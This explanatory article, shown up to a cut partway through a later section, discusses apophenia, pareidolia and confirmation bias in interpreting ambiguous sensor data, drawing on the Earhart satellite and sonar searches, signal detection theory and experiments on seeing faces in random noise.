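# Apophenia and Confirmation Bias in Interpreting Ambiguous Sensor Data

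## What are apophenia, pareidolia and confirmation bias, and what makes a reading ambiguous?

Apophenia is the perception of meaningful patterns or connections in unrelated or random material. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Both cause trouble when an observer has to interpret a faint or noisy measurement, such as a blurred photograph, a sonar trace, a hissing recording or a count of dim flashes. Astronomers, radiologists and sonar operators all sometimes report signals that are not there.

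In 2020 Mike Ashmore, a US Navy veteran, was looking through satellite images of Nikumaroro, a small Pacific atoll, when he noticed a long shape in the lagoon that looked to him like an aircraft wing. Amelia Earhart, the American pilot, vanished in July 1937 while trying to fly around the world, and one theory is that she landed on Nikumaroro and died there as a castaway. Hunt (2025), in *An object in a satellite image defies explanation*, reported the views of two people who had studied the case for years. Rick Pettigrew, an archaeologist who directs the Archaeological Legacy Institute in Oregon, thought the shape was the wreck of Earhart's Lockheed Electra. Ric Gillespie, who founded The International Group for Historic Aircraft Recovery and has visited the island 11 times, saw "very clearly a tree", a pandanus. Both men believe that Earhart landed on the island, but they disagreed about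 what the image showed.

Pettigrew's expedition reached the lagoon in October 2026 and surveyed it with side-scan sonar and a magnetometer, which detects iron and steel. The expedition found no metal, according to National Geographic's *New Search for Amelia Earhart's Plane Comes Up Empty* (2026). The shape was probably a collection of large trees, most of which had since broken up and washed away, according to the expedition's statement in JC Post's *Was it Amelia Earhart's plane?* (2026).

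Gillespie was much closer, but this does not show that he read the image without bias. He believed the surf had destroyed the Electra around 7 July 1937, so a wreck in the lagoon would have contradicted his theory. He had also been to the spot and noticed nothing unusual. That visit gave him context, which is information about a case that reaches the observer from outside the record. Both men had beliefs and context when they interpreted the same few pixels.

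### Apophenia and pareidolia

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word apophenia, as *Apophänie*, in a 1958 book on the beginnings of schizophrenia. His patients were all soldiers who had an acute episode in 1941 or 1942, according to Frankfurt Rights' catalogue entry for the book, *The onset of schizophrenia*. Conrad described an illness that begins with a stage he called the trema, after stage fright. The patient senses that something has changed but cannot say what, and neutral events or remarks start to carry a special significance, often one that concerns the patient personally. In the next stage, the apophany, the meaning seems to become clear. The philosophical paper *Do delusions have and give meaning?* explains that patients experience this as a revelation that relieves the earlier sense of doom. The psychiatric review *Understanding delusions* lists three further stages: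 the psychosis intensifies, the new meanings harden into a new view of the world, and a lasting withdrawn state remains.

Conrad defined apophenia as an "unmotivated seeing of connections" that comes with "a specific feeling of abnormal meaningfulness". People now use the word for only the first part of this definition. They apply it to a gambler who sees streaks in roulette numbers, or to anyone who finds a figure in a smudge, without its original associations with dread, relief, self-reference and illness. In 2008 the writer Michael Shermer proposed a separate word, "patternicity", for the ordinary tendency, but people still use apophenia for both the ordinary and the clinical kinds.

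A clinician could recognise Conrad's apophany partly from how it felt to the patient. Apophenia in the everyday sense has no special feel, and the word applies only if the pattern is not really there, so someone has to know what the record contains before applying it. A critic who called Pettigrew's reading apophenia in 2025 would have been guessing, although correctly.

Pareidolia is the perceptual form of apophenia, in which a person sees or hears a definite thing, such as a face or a voice, in a vague stimulus. The psychiatrist Karl Ludwig Kahlbaum introduced the German term in 1866, building it from Greek words for "beside" and "image". Examples include seeing the Man in the Moon or animals in clouds and hearing voices in the hum of a fan, and in experiments people report faces in images of pure noise. Pareidolia need not involve a false belief, since almost everyone who sees the Man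 in the Moon knows that it is an arrangement of dark plains. Pareidolia becomes a measurement error only when the observer treats the resemblance as a detection.

### How confirmation bias differs

Apophenia produces a pattern, while confirmation bias makes observers more likely to keep a pattern or hypothesis they already have. Confirmation bias can affect which evidence they look for, how they interpret unclear details, or how much weight they give each detail when reaching a conclusion. It often occurs together with motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want, but the two are distinct. For example, a doctor who has read "suspected fracture" on a referral may lean towards finding a fracture without wanting to find one.

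Another Earhart search shows how hard they are to separate in practice. In January 2024 the exploration company Deep Sea Vision released a grainy sonar image from the floor of the Pacific, and its founder, Tony Romeo, believed it showed the Electra. In *Has Amelia Earhart's plane really been found?* (Hartigan, 2024), David Jourdan, an engineer whose own company had led three searches for the plane, objected that the wings in the image swept backwards, whereas the Electra's ran straight across. Romeo replied that the movement of the underwater vehicle had distorted the wings, and pointed to the twin tail fins, which very few aircraft have. In November 2024 the team went back and took a high-resolution image, which showed a natural rock formation (Treisman, 2024, *Ocean explorers hoped they photographed Amelia Earhart's plane*).

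Romeo's reply was reasonable, because motion does distort sonar images. But he attributed the feature that did not fit to distortion and accepted the feature that did fit as real, though he could not tell from the image alone which was which. This looks like confirmation bias, but it may equally have been motivated reasoning. Romeo had sold his real estate holdings to buy the vehicle, so he had reasons to want the image to show the plane as well as reasons to expect it to. A single case is not enough to tell which of the two was at work.

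### From source to report

A reading passes through five stages, and different errors enter at each.

| Stage | In the 2024 sonar search | Errors that enter here |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A rock formation about 15,000 feet down | Coincidence: a natural object happens to have a familiar shape |
| Sensor | Low-frequency sonar on a moving vehicle | Blur, distortion and poor calibration; confirmation bias in the choice of where to search |
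| Record | One stored image | Missing repeats, missing settings, lost data |
| Observer | A crew looking for an Electra | Pareidolia; confirmation bias and motivated reasoning in weighing the details |
| Report | A press release, then headlines | Too great a readiness to announce; doubts that drop out in the retelling |

Sensor errors can mislead even an unbiased observer, so a wrong reading does not by itself prove apophenia or confirmation bias. An observer's beliefs can also influence a reading well before anyone looks at a record. Deep Sea Vision chose its search area using a theory that Earhart's navigator, Fred Noonan, had failed to allow for the International Date Line. Any plane-shaped object found there would therefore already match the location the theory predicted.

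How a reading is reported also matters. In its press release, Deep Sea Vision admitted to a "great deal of internal debate" about whether to publish the image, and Romeo said the crew had left a celebratory bottle of 1937 whiskey unopened because nothing was official yet. Headlines around the world still announced a possible discovery, and the people furthest from the sonar record had the least access to the reasons for doubt.

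### What makes a record ambiguous

A record is ambiguous when more than one plausible source could have produced it. A common reason is that the signal is near the limit of what the sensor can detect. The long sound waves of low-frequency sonar cannot resolve fine detail, as Jourdan explained to Hartigan. They show only coarse outlines, which many objects share, and promising images sometimes turn out on a second look to be geology.

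A reading can also be ambiguous because information about the measurement is missing. NASA's *UAP Independent Study Team Final Report* (2023) attributes the poor state of analysis of "unidentified anomalous phenomena", or unexplained sightings, to poor sensor calibration and a lack of multiple measurements, sensor metadata and baseline data. Calibration relates a sensor's output to a known quantity, and without it analysts cannot convert a bright patch into a temperature or a size. A repeat measurement distinguishes a lasting object from a momentary glitch. Metadata include the time, the viewing angle and the settings. Baseline data show what ordinary things look like through the same sensor. The sonar search lacked at least a repeat measurement. The crew found the image in files they had thought corrupted, when it was too late to return to the site, and the vehicle's camera had broken early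 in the expedition.

Ambiguity can also persist in a clear record, when several causes would leave the same trace. The shape in the Nikumaroro lagoon had a reflective surface that its proponents took for metal, but it was a carbonate crust, a shiny coating of coral sand that the expedition also found on other debris nearby. The date the shape appeared was also ambiguous. Pettigrew's institute collected 26 satellite images from 2009 to 2021 and found that the shape first became visible on 27 April 2015, shortly after Tropical Cyclone Pam. The Archaeology Channel's *The Taraia Object*, the institute's own page on the project, argues that the storm surge swept away sediment that had covered a wreck. According to the same page, the surge also uprooted many trees along the island's western shore, so the storm might just as well have left a pile of trees in the lagoon.

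The likelihood ratio expresses this point as a number. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the signal is present than if it is absent, so evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 is worthless. Suppose, for illustration, that a sunken aircraft would look shiny from above 60% of the time and a crusted tree 50% of the time. The ratio is then 60/50, or 1.2, and the shine is almost worthless as evidence, however striking it looks.

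More data of the same kind do little to help here. The institute later acquired four more satellite images, but none could distinguish metal from crust because all of them recorded reflected light. The magnetometer could help because an Electra, unlike a tree, has steel cables. Ambiguity also depends on which causes the observer has thought of. Someone who does not know that coral sand can give wood a shiny coat will not find the shine ambiguous, and will feel more confident than the evidence warrants.

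### Signal detection theory

An observer who reports many signals may be good at detecting them or may just say yes easily. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed from work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, separates these two possibilities. The observer says yes or no to each record in a set where it is already known which records contain a signal and which contain only noise. A yes is a hit if the signal is present and a false alarm if it is absent.

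The standard model assumes that each record gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies at random. For noise alone the evidence follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A signal moves the whole curve up by a distance d′ ("d-prime"), and this distance is the observer's sensitivity. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold k. Let z(p) be the function that converts a proportion p into the matching position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The model then gives z(hits) = d′ − k and z(false alarms) = −k. Subtracting the second from the first removes the threshold:

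d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes:

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The value c equals k − d′/2, the signed distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. The observer favours neither answer when c = 0 and leans towards saying yes when c is negative.

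Suppose an observer with d′ = 1 judges 100 records with a signal and 100 without. The first two rows below show the effect of moving the criterion from 0 to −0.5 while sensitivity stays the same. The last row shows a more sensitive observer for comparison.

| d′ | c | Hits | False alarms | Yes reports out of 200 | Share of yes reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 100 | 69% |
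| 1 | −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 134 | 63% |
| 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 100 | 84% |

The shift in criterion adds 34 reports, 15 of real signals and 19 of noise, but the observer is no better at telling the two apart. Counting only hits would make the second observer look as good as the third, so hits alone are a poor measure of skill. The share of reports that are correct also depends on how common signals are, and here they make up half the records, far more than in most real searches.

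A low criterion can be appropriate, depending on the consequences of each kind of error. Pettigrew told Hunt that "it would be a crime for nobody to go there and look", and deciding to look requires little evidence because a false alarm would mean a wasted voyage. Announcing that the shape was "very likely" the Electra, as his team did before it sailed, required much more. The same observer can reasonably use a lower criterion for investigating than for reporting.

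Both d′ and c are calculated from many judgements, so neither can be calculated for a single reading of a single image. A change in c also doesn't show whether the observer's perception changed or only the amount of evidence they require before reporting an aircraft. An expectation that made every record, including the empty ones, look a little more like an aircraft would lower c and leave d′ unchanged. So would a decision to say "aircraft" on weaker evidence. The first observer would be seeing more aircraft and the second only reporting more, but their scores would be identical.

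## Why do people see faces and figures in random noise?

People see faces and figures in noise partly because the visual system responds to very sketchy versions of familiar objects, and partly because instructions and expectations make them willing to accept a weak resemblance. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that use images known to contain only noise, so every reported sighting is a false alarm.

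### The noise task

Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, ran a typical version of the experiment with 699 students in California. Each image showed dark blobs of three sizes scattered at random. In the first 40 trials, the researchers blended a photograph of a face into half of the images, and the students pressed a key to report whether they saw a face. The next 40 trials had fainter faces. Then, without telling the students, the researchers stopped adding faces for 40 more practice trials and all 480 trials of the main experiment. Each image appeared for at most 0.6 seconds. A second group looked for letters instead of faces, and a third looked for faces in images that all had an oval in the middle.

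The students reported a face or letter on 32% to 36% of the pure-noise trials, depending on the group. Most said afterwards that they were convinced some of these images had contained one. A few guessed the trick and never reported anything.

In the easy block of the first experiment, the students whose data the researchers analysed detected 97% of the real faces and reported faces in only 5% of the empty images. In the main experiment, the same students reported faces in 39% of the images, although the noise was of the same kind. (The rate for the whole group was 32%, but the analysis left out anyone with fewer than five false alarms.) The instructions probably explain much of the rise. The researchers had told the students to answer "face" about half the time, and that they might feel they were guessing but could be quite accurate. The students could meet that quota with correct answers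 while half of the images contained faces, but afterwards they could meet it only by reporting faces in noise.

Other experiments support this explanation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing Jesus in toast*, led participants to believe that half of a set of pure-noise images held a target, and got false-alarm rates close to those of the California students. Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023), in *No common factor for illusory percepts*, reused the same images but told participants only that the targets would be very hard to see, without saying how many images held one. The false-alarm rate fell to about 10%, and 30% of participants made no false alarms. The two experiments also differed in their screens and surroundings, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

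The lowest false-alarm rate comes from a clinical test. In *The Pareidolia Test*, Mamiya, Nishio and colleagues (2016) showed 40 noise images, eight of which contained a face, to 20 healthy people with an average age of 79. Participants had up to 30 seconds per image to point to any face they saw. They averaged 0.2 false alarms each across the 32 images without a face.

| Experiment | Instruction | Time per image | False alarms on pure noise |
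|---|---|---|---|
| Rieth and colleagues | Report a target about half the time | Up to 0.6 s | 32–36% |
| Liu and colleagues | Half of the images hold a target | Brief | 34% (faces), 38% (letters) |
| Lhotka and colleagues | Targets are very hard to see | 0.15 s | About 10% |
| Mamiya and colleagues, healthy group | Say whether there is a face and point to it | Up to 30 s | Under 1% |

The participants and images also differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one change. But the idea that people have a fixed tendency to see faces in noise is hard to reconcile with measured rates that range from under 1% to more than a third.

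### Reverse correlation

A student who presses "face" a third of the time might be seeing faces or just pressing keys. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, investigated this using reverse correlation. They showed observers white noise, in which every pixel varies independently, and told them to look for the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. There was no S and no smile, but the observers "firmly believed" that they had perceived them.

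The researcher shows many noise images and records a yes or no for each. The researcher then averages the images that got a yes and subtracts, pixel by pixel, the average of those that got a no. The resulting classification image shows where the accepted images tended to be darker or lighter than the rejected ones.

Why this should recover what the observer had in mind takes a little mathematics. Suppose the pixel values n₁, n₂, … are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the observer compares each image with a mental template, which gives each pixel a weight t₁, t₂, …, scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The match between image and template is

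m = t₁n₁ + t₂n₂ + …

and the observer says yes when m exceeds some threshold. Let M be the average match among the accepted images. The average value of pixel i in those images is then

average of nᵢ over accepted images = M × tᵢ

M is the same for every pixel, so the average of the accepted images is a faint copy of the template. If an observer presses keys at random, M = 0 and the average is a uniform grey. If an observer guesses only some of the time, M is smaller and the copy is fainter, but its shape does not change.

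The copy is very faint. If the observer says yes to half of the images, M is about 0.8. With a template spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, each weight is 0.01, so the average of each pixel shifts by only 0.008 of a standard deviation. The random error in an average of N images is 1/√N, so it takes about 15,600 accepted images to reduce this error to the size of the shift. Gosselin and Schyns therefore tested a few observers over several sessions. Rieth and colleagues instead used only 480 images and pooled the answers of hundreds of students. Their blobs were also larger than a single pixel, which reduces the number of trials needed but blurs the result.

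The pooled classification image for letters showed a dark patch in the centre, where the practice letters had been. Surprisingly, the one for faces did not look like a face. Its dark patches were scattered, with a bias to the left, even though every practice face had been in the centre. When the researchers added an oval to all the images, the classification image did show dark areas roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth would be. They suggest that without the oval, the students accepted face-like patterns anywhere in the image, which blurred the average, but they could not rule out that each student expected a face in a different place. Individual results can be clearer. The psychology site cogsci.nl reproduces classification images from five participants in a 2012 experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns, which show reasonably clear outlines of faces.

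These results rule out random key-pressing, but they do not establish that anyone saw a face. An observer who feels obliged to say yes to half of the images, and picks the half that look most like a face, would produce the same classification image as one who vividly sees a face each time. Brain imaging provides some evidence for a real perceptual effect but does not fully settle the matter. Liu and colleagues found that the right fusiform face area, which responds more strongly to faces than to most other objects, was more active when participants reported faces in noise than when they reported letters. The same region in the left hemisphere responded to both, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*. Participants with more face-like classification images also had stronger face-specific activity on the right. However, Rieth and colleagues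 point out that the fusiform face area is also active when people merely imagine or anticipate a face, so activity there doesn't show that the participants mistook noise for one.

### Figures that people find without a target

Nobody tells a person looking at a cloud which shape to expect. Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate this situation in *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*. Their 81 participants, aged 20 to 78, each looked at three photographs of natural scenes and one white-noise image, for five minutes per image. The researchers asked them to let their imagination run free, draw everything they could see apart from the actual objects in the photographs, and name each thing as they drew it.

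Participants found a median of nine figures per image, and individuals found anywhere from 2 to 42. The number of figures did not differ significantly between the photographs and the noise. Only about 20 people saw each image, so the numbers may not be equal, but any difference was small compared with the differences between people. The kind of figure did depend on the image. Things from the natural world made up about 75% of the figures in photographs and 59% of those in noise, while human-made things such as tools made up 15% and 28%. People also tended to report human figures early in the five minutes and tools later. Göbel and colleagues suggest that photographs offer curves and edges that the visual system groups into living things, whereas noise leaves people to draw on their own ideas.

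The experiment measures how easily people can find resemblances in noise when they try. The figures were not false alarms in the sense used so far, because the participants had been told to use their imagination and did not claim that the noise actually contained a dog. Nine figures in five minutes is a lot, so an analyst who studies a blurred image long enough to find one interesting shape has learned almost nothing about what the image contains.

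About 40% of the figures were animals, far more than any other category. Partos, Cropper and Rawlings (2016) found a different mix in *You Don't See What I See*, in which 102 Australian students described aloud anything meaningful they saw in 180 images, half of them pure noise. Among the more elaborate false alarms, 36% were human faces or facial features, 25% were animals or mythical creatures and 20% were human-like figures. The students had six seconds per image, compared with five minutes in the other experiment, and some of the images did contain cartoon animals or scenery. Living things dominated in both experiments, but the balance between faces and animals seems to depend on the set-up.

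Partos and colleagues also filtered their images so that some contained only broad patches of light and dark and others only fine grain. Elaborate false alarms were much more common with the coarse images. Low-frequency sonar images are coarse in the same way.

### A fast detector or an active interpretation?

Psychologists have two main explanations of why an object can look like a face. One is that the brain has a mechanism that finds faces quickly and accepts such a wide range of patterns that an electrical socket or a slice of toast sometimes triggers it. The other is that a person inspects something ambiguous and works out what it could be, so whether they see a face depends on their attention and prior expectations.

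Saurels, Peluso and Taubert (2024), in *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision*, tested whether people's eyes move faster to objects that look like faces. Twenty-four people looked at a central point until two pictures appeared, one on each side, and then had to look as fast as possible at the picture of food. The other picture showed something inedible, such as a vehicle or an appliance. Some of the foods happened to look like a face, and the researchers matched each of these with an ordinary picture of the same kind of food. When the pictures were 10.8 degrees from the central point, participants' eyes moved faster to the foods with illusory faces than to the matched ones. At 6.5 degrees there was no advantage.

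Saurels and colleagues argued that interpretation requires the sharp detail of central vision, so an effect that survives only further out must come from the detector. But a picture further from the centre is blurrier and therefore more ambiguous, so a supporter of the interpretation account might have predicted the same result. Both positions also lie outside the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, and a broadly tuned detector ought to have helped at 6.5 degrees too. Saurels and colleagues think the extra detail available there may correct the error. The better evidence for the detector account is that faces were irrelevant to the task of finding food. This evidence is also imperfect, because each participant searched for faces in the same pictures in another block of trials, and half of them did that block first.

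Recordings from inside the brain give stronger support. In *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025) studied 44 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. The patients watched pictures of objects at six per second, and every sixth picture was either a human face or an object that looked like one. A brain response common to all the pictures would repeat six times a second, so a response that repeated once a second could come only from something that distinguished the sixth picture from the others. The patients' only task was to watch a small cross for colour changes, so nothing directed them to look for faces.

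Most (89%) of the recording sites that responded selectively to face-like objects also responded selectively to human faces. The response to the objects was much weaker, but it began early and followed a similar course over time. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues conclude that these findings challenge the idea that higher brain regions interpret the object as a face and then send that interpretation back to lower regions.

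*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, a 2024 study of macaques, found that face cells respond more to the parts of an illusory face than to their arrangement. The researchers showed eight monkeys 100 pictures of objects with illusory faces and 100 matched pictures without them. They also cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, which kept the parts but destroyed the face. If face cells respond mainly to the parts, an early response in a face region may be caused by something round and dark like an eye, even if the person or monkey doesn't see a face.

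Both of the tests that favour the detector account used objects with parts resembling eyes and mouths. Random noise has such parts only by accident, and the evidence from noise favours the interpretation account. People reported letters in noise at least as often as faces, and the visual system cannot have evolved a letter detector, because writing is only a few thousand years old. The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the instructions. The detector account therefore seems mostly right for face-like objects, while the interpretation account explains more of what people see in pure noise. Seeing an aircraft in a sonar image is closer to the noise case, since an evolved detector for aircraft is no more likely than one for letters.

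The two processes can also work one after the other. Göbel and colleagues describe earlier recordings in which the brain's response to an illusory face resembled its response to a real face after about 100 milliseconds, but its response to an ordinary object by about 250 milliseconds. This would explain why people can see a face in toast and still know that it is toast.

### When false alarms pay

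A short formula shows how low the criterion should be when a miss costs more than a false alarm. Suppose that a signal is present with probability p before the observer looks at the record, and that the record has likelihood ratio L. The odds that the signal is present, after looking, are

L × p/(1−p)

Saying "present" risks a false alarm, and saying "absent" risks a miss. The expected cost of saying "present" is lower when the odds of a signal exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Rearranging this gives the rule

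say "present" when L > (1−p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

If p = 0.1 and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9 × 1/50 = 0.18. The observer should say "present" even when the evidence is 5.5 times as probable under noise as under a signal. At the threshold, the probability of a signal is about 2%.

The next table shows this for an observer with d′ = 1 who judges 1,000 records, 100 of which contain a signal. The penalty is 1 unit for a false alarm and 50 for a miss.

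| Rule for saying "present" | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L above 9 (treats both errors as equally costly) | 3 | 95.5 | 4,779 |
| L above 0.18 | 799 | 1.3 | 866 |
| Always | 900 | 0 | 900 |

The best rule gives a false alarm on about 89% of the empty records, but its average loss is less than a fifth of the cautious rule's. It is only slightly better than answering yes to every record, because an observer with d′ = 1 gets too little information from each record to do much better.

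Many researchers think human perception evolved to tolerate false alarms in order to avoid missing real threats. An animal that runs from a rustle in the grass loses a little time if it was only the wind, while one that ignores a predator may die. According to a Spanish-language summary on escepticos.es, a simple 2008 mathematical model by the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko showed that natural selection can favour such superstitious behaviour, and that the behaviour can persist after the original reason for it has gone. Göbel and colleagues similarly propose that the brain has specialised systems for faces and animals that work this way. They cite experiments in which people noticed changes to animals in a scene faster and more accurately than changes to objects, a difference that familiarity could not explain.

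This kind of explanation warrants caution because nobody has measured the losses and probabilities in the formula for our ancestors. A low threshold would be beneficial under certain values, but one can justify almost any threshold by choosing the values freely. The argument also concerns how an animal should act rather than what it should see. An animal that ran from every rustle would be just as safe if it never had the experience of seeing a predator.

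Learning is a competing explanation. People spend their lives looking at faces and animals, and Göbel and colleagues accept that experience may contribute to the bias. Children aged three to five already see faces in objects, according to Cerrahoğlu and colleagues, but the tendency then increases with age, which fits learning fairly well. Evidence from monkeys, which might show that the tendency is evolutionarily old, is mixed. Saurels and colleagues cite findings that macaques prefer to look at objects with illusory faces and lose this preference after the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, is removed. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues think more recent evidence suggests that only humans see illusory faces.

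People do not seem to have a generally low threshold for saying yes, either. In their second experiment, Partos and colleagues asked 95 students whether noisy images contained a face, and half of the images did. They measured each student's criterion as β, the likelihood ratio at which the student switches from no to yes, which is the same quantity as the threshold in the formula. When half of the images contain a face and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best value is 1. The average was 2.0, and about 70% of the students were above 1, so most of them were too reluctant to report a face.

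Even if evolution set a low threshold for detecting predators, it would be too low for most searches with instruments. If only one record in 1,000 contains a signal, and a miss is still 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises from 0.18 to 20.

### Who sees more in noise?

Some people make many more false alarms than others. One trait linked to this is schizotypy, a range of personality characteristics in the general population that resemble mild psychotic symptoms, such as unusual perceptual experiences or odd beliefs. A high schizotypy score does not mean that a person is ill. In both of their experiments, Partos and colleagues found that students who reported more unusual experiences made more false alarms. The second experiment showed that these students had a lower criterion and lower sensitivity. The score accounted for only a modest share of the variation in false alarms,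 about 9%.

Stuke, Kress and colleagues (2021), in *Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals*, found a much stronger relationship. They asked 39 adults in Berlin to look for faces in 100 noisy images, 40 of which contained one. They then used a model to estimate each person's "prior", meaning how strongly the person expected, before looking, to see a face, and, separately, how well the person told faces from noise. The prior correlated with proneness to hallucinations (r = 0.50) and to delusions (r = 0.46). Unlike Partos and colleagues, they found no clear relationship between this proneness and the ability to tell faces from noise.

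The model cannot show that these people expected faces more strongly, despite its use of the word "prior". In its equations, the prior depends only on the average of the log odds of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The prior is therefore effectively a criterion, and like a criterion it cannot distinguish between seeing more faces and reporting more. The size of the correlation is also doubtful. Lhotka and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,000 people in which the correlation between hallucinatory experiences and false alarms was only 0.14.

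Studies of paranormal belief show a similar pattern. Partos and colleagues review experiments in which believers named degraded drawings faster than sceptics but less accurately, and were more likely to see a face in a jumbled one. In the work that Göbel and colleagues cite, everyone had some bias towards seeing human features, but people with paranormal or religious beliefs needed less evidence before reporting them and had more false alarms. The studies do not show whether seeing more things leads to such beliefs or the beliefs make people readier to report what they see.

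There is probably no single trait that a test could measure to identify people prone to all these errors. Lhotka and colleagues showed 82 young adults four bistable illusions, which are images that flip between two interpretations, such as a vase and two facing profiles. The participants also did the noise task, looked for chance resemblances in a set of photographs, and completed questionnaires about hallucinations and delusions. The rates at which the illusions flipped correlated with one another, but not with results on the noise task, the photographs or the questionnaires. People who found more figures in the photographs tended to have higher delusion scores (r = 0.36). Results on the noise task did not correlate significantly with any other measure, including the photographs, but so many participants made no false alarms that the task may have been unable to show a relationship.

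The largest differences are in people with certain brain diseases. Dementia with Lewy bodies often causes visual hallucinations. Mamiya and colleagues compared 52 patients who had it with 52 patients who had Alzheimer's disease of similar severity and with the 20 healthy people described above. On average, the Lewy body patients reported a face in 7.3 of the 32 empty noise images, the Alzheimer's patients in 1.1 and the healthy group in 0.2. The Lewy body patients who had hallucinations averaged 8.6, and those who did not averaged 2.4.

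A low criterion cannot be the whole explanation, because the Lewy body patients also missed more of the real faces than the other groups did. A score combining the noise images with a set of blurred photographs correctly classified 81% of the Lewy body patients and 92% of the Alzheimer's patients. The test takes about 15 minutes.

Researchers also use the noise test in Parkinson's disease, which involves the same protein deposits. In *Structural MRI study of Pareidolia and Visual Hallucinations in Drug–Naïve Parkinson's disease* (2024), examiners asked patients who said something like "it looks like a face" whether the image contained an actual face or only something similar to one. They counted only the first answer as pareidolia. This definition is stricter than the usual one, and most of the experiments on healthy people did not ask this question.

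Temporary states, as well as lasting traits, might affect whether people see patterns in noise, but the evidence that lacking control has this effect has not held up well. In *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) reported six experiments in which people who lacked control were more likely to see images in noise, false correlations in stock market information, and conspiracies. In one experiment, some students recalled a situation they could not control, such as being a passenger in a car accident, while others recalled one they could. Whitson and Galinsky concluded that people look for patterns to satisfy a need for structure. In 2018, however, the psychologists Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder reported that experimental manipulations of personal control did not increase illusory pattern perception, so there is little reason to assume that an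 anxious or powerless observer will find more in a noisy record.

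## How does expecting a result change what an observer finds?

Expecting a result can affect where people look for evidence, how they interpret an unclear record, and when they stop checking. These effects are easy to confuse because each can lead an observer to report what they expected. Expecting a result is also different from wanting it, and most participants in the experiments below had no reason to care what the answer was.

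### Where people look

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. Most people guessed something like "increasing by 2" and proposed sets such as 6, 8, 10. These always fitted, and many participants became confident that they had found the rule. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so only a set that broke their guess, such as 2, 4, 7, could have shown them their mistake.

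Psychologists have often used this result as an example of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) disagreed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They described the participants' strategy as positive testing, which means checking cases where one expects the answer to be yes, and argued that it is often a good way to find out that a guess is wrong. It failed in Wason's task because the guess was narrower than the rule. The next table shows what would happen to someone who guessed "increasing by 2" if the real rule were different.

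| Real rule | Positive test that exposes the error | Negative test that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (Wason's rule) | None exists | 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 | None exists |

People usually don't know which of these situations they are in, but Klayman and Ha showed that they can still work out which kind of test is more likely to expose an error. Suppose that a proportion p of all cases have some property, and that the hypothesis picks out the same proportion p. Let e be the proportion of all cases that the hypothesis wrongly includes. Because the two groups are the same size, the hypothesis must also wrongly leave out a proportion e. The chance of exposing an error is then

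positive test: e/p

negative test: e/(1−p)

so a positive test is (1−p)/p times as likely to expose an error. Positive tests are better whenever the property is rare, meaning that p is below one half.

For example, suppose that one patch of seabed in 100 contains a wreck, and that an analyst flags one patch in 100, but half of the flagged patches contain no wreck. Revisiting a flagged patch has a 1 in 2 chance of exposing a mistake, compared with 1 in 198 for an unflagged patch. Deep Sea Vision carried out a positive test when it returned to its plane-shaped object with better sonar, and it found that it had been wrong.

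Positive testing can't find wrecks in places the analyst has ruled out, which matters if missing one would have serious consequences. It also depends on reliable answers. Wason always told his participants correctly whether a set fitted his rule, and Klayman and Ha list error-free feedback as one of the simplifying assumptions of such experiments. An observer with a noisy record has to judge the answer themselves, and their expectation can affect that judgment too.

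People did much better on Wason's task when the psychologist Ryan Tweney and his colleagues changed its wording in 1980. Instead of saying that each set of numbers did or didn't fit a rule, the researchers said it was either a "DAX" or a "MED". Participants used even fewer negative tests than usual, but they ran positive tests on both categories and so found the boundary between them. An image analyst might benefit similarly from asking what a fallen tree would look like, as well as whether the shape is an aircraft.

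### How people interpret unclear images

Bruner and Potter (1964) showed that an early look at a poor image can make a better image harder to recognise. Adults watched pictures of common objects come slowly into focus, starting from one of three levels of blur. The blurrier the starting point, the worse they were at identifying the object. In another experiment, some people watched pictures go from extreme to moderate blur and others watched the reverse. Both groups saw the same range of images, but those who watched the pictures become clearer did far worse.

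Bruner and Potter thought that people formed wrong guesses from the blurred picture and then had trouble giving them up. *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, a later paper on the same effect, notes that experiments in 1946 and 1951 had also found that an early blurred view delayed recognition. The effect is a problem for anyone who sees a coarse sonar image before a sharp one, although it only delays recognition.

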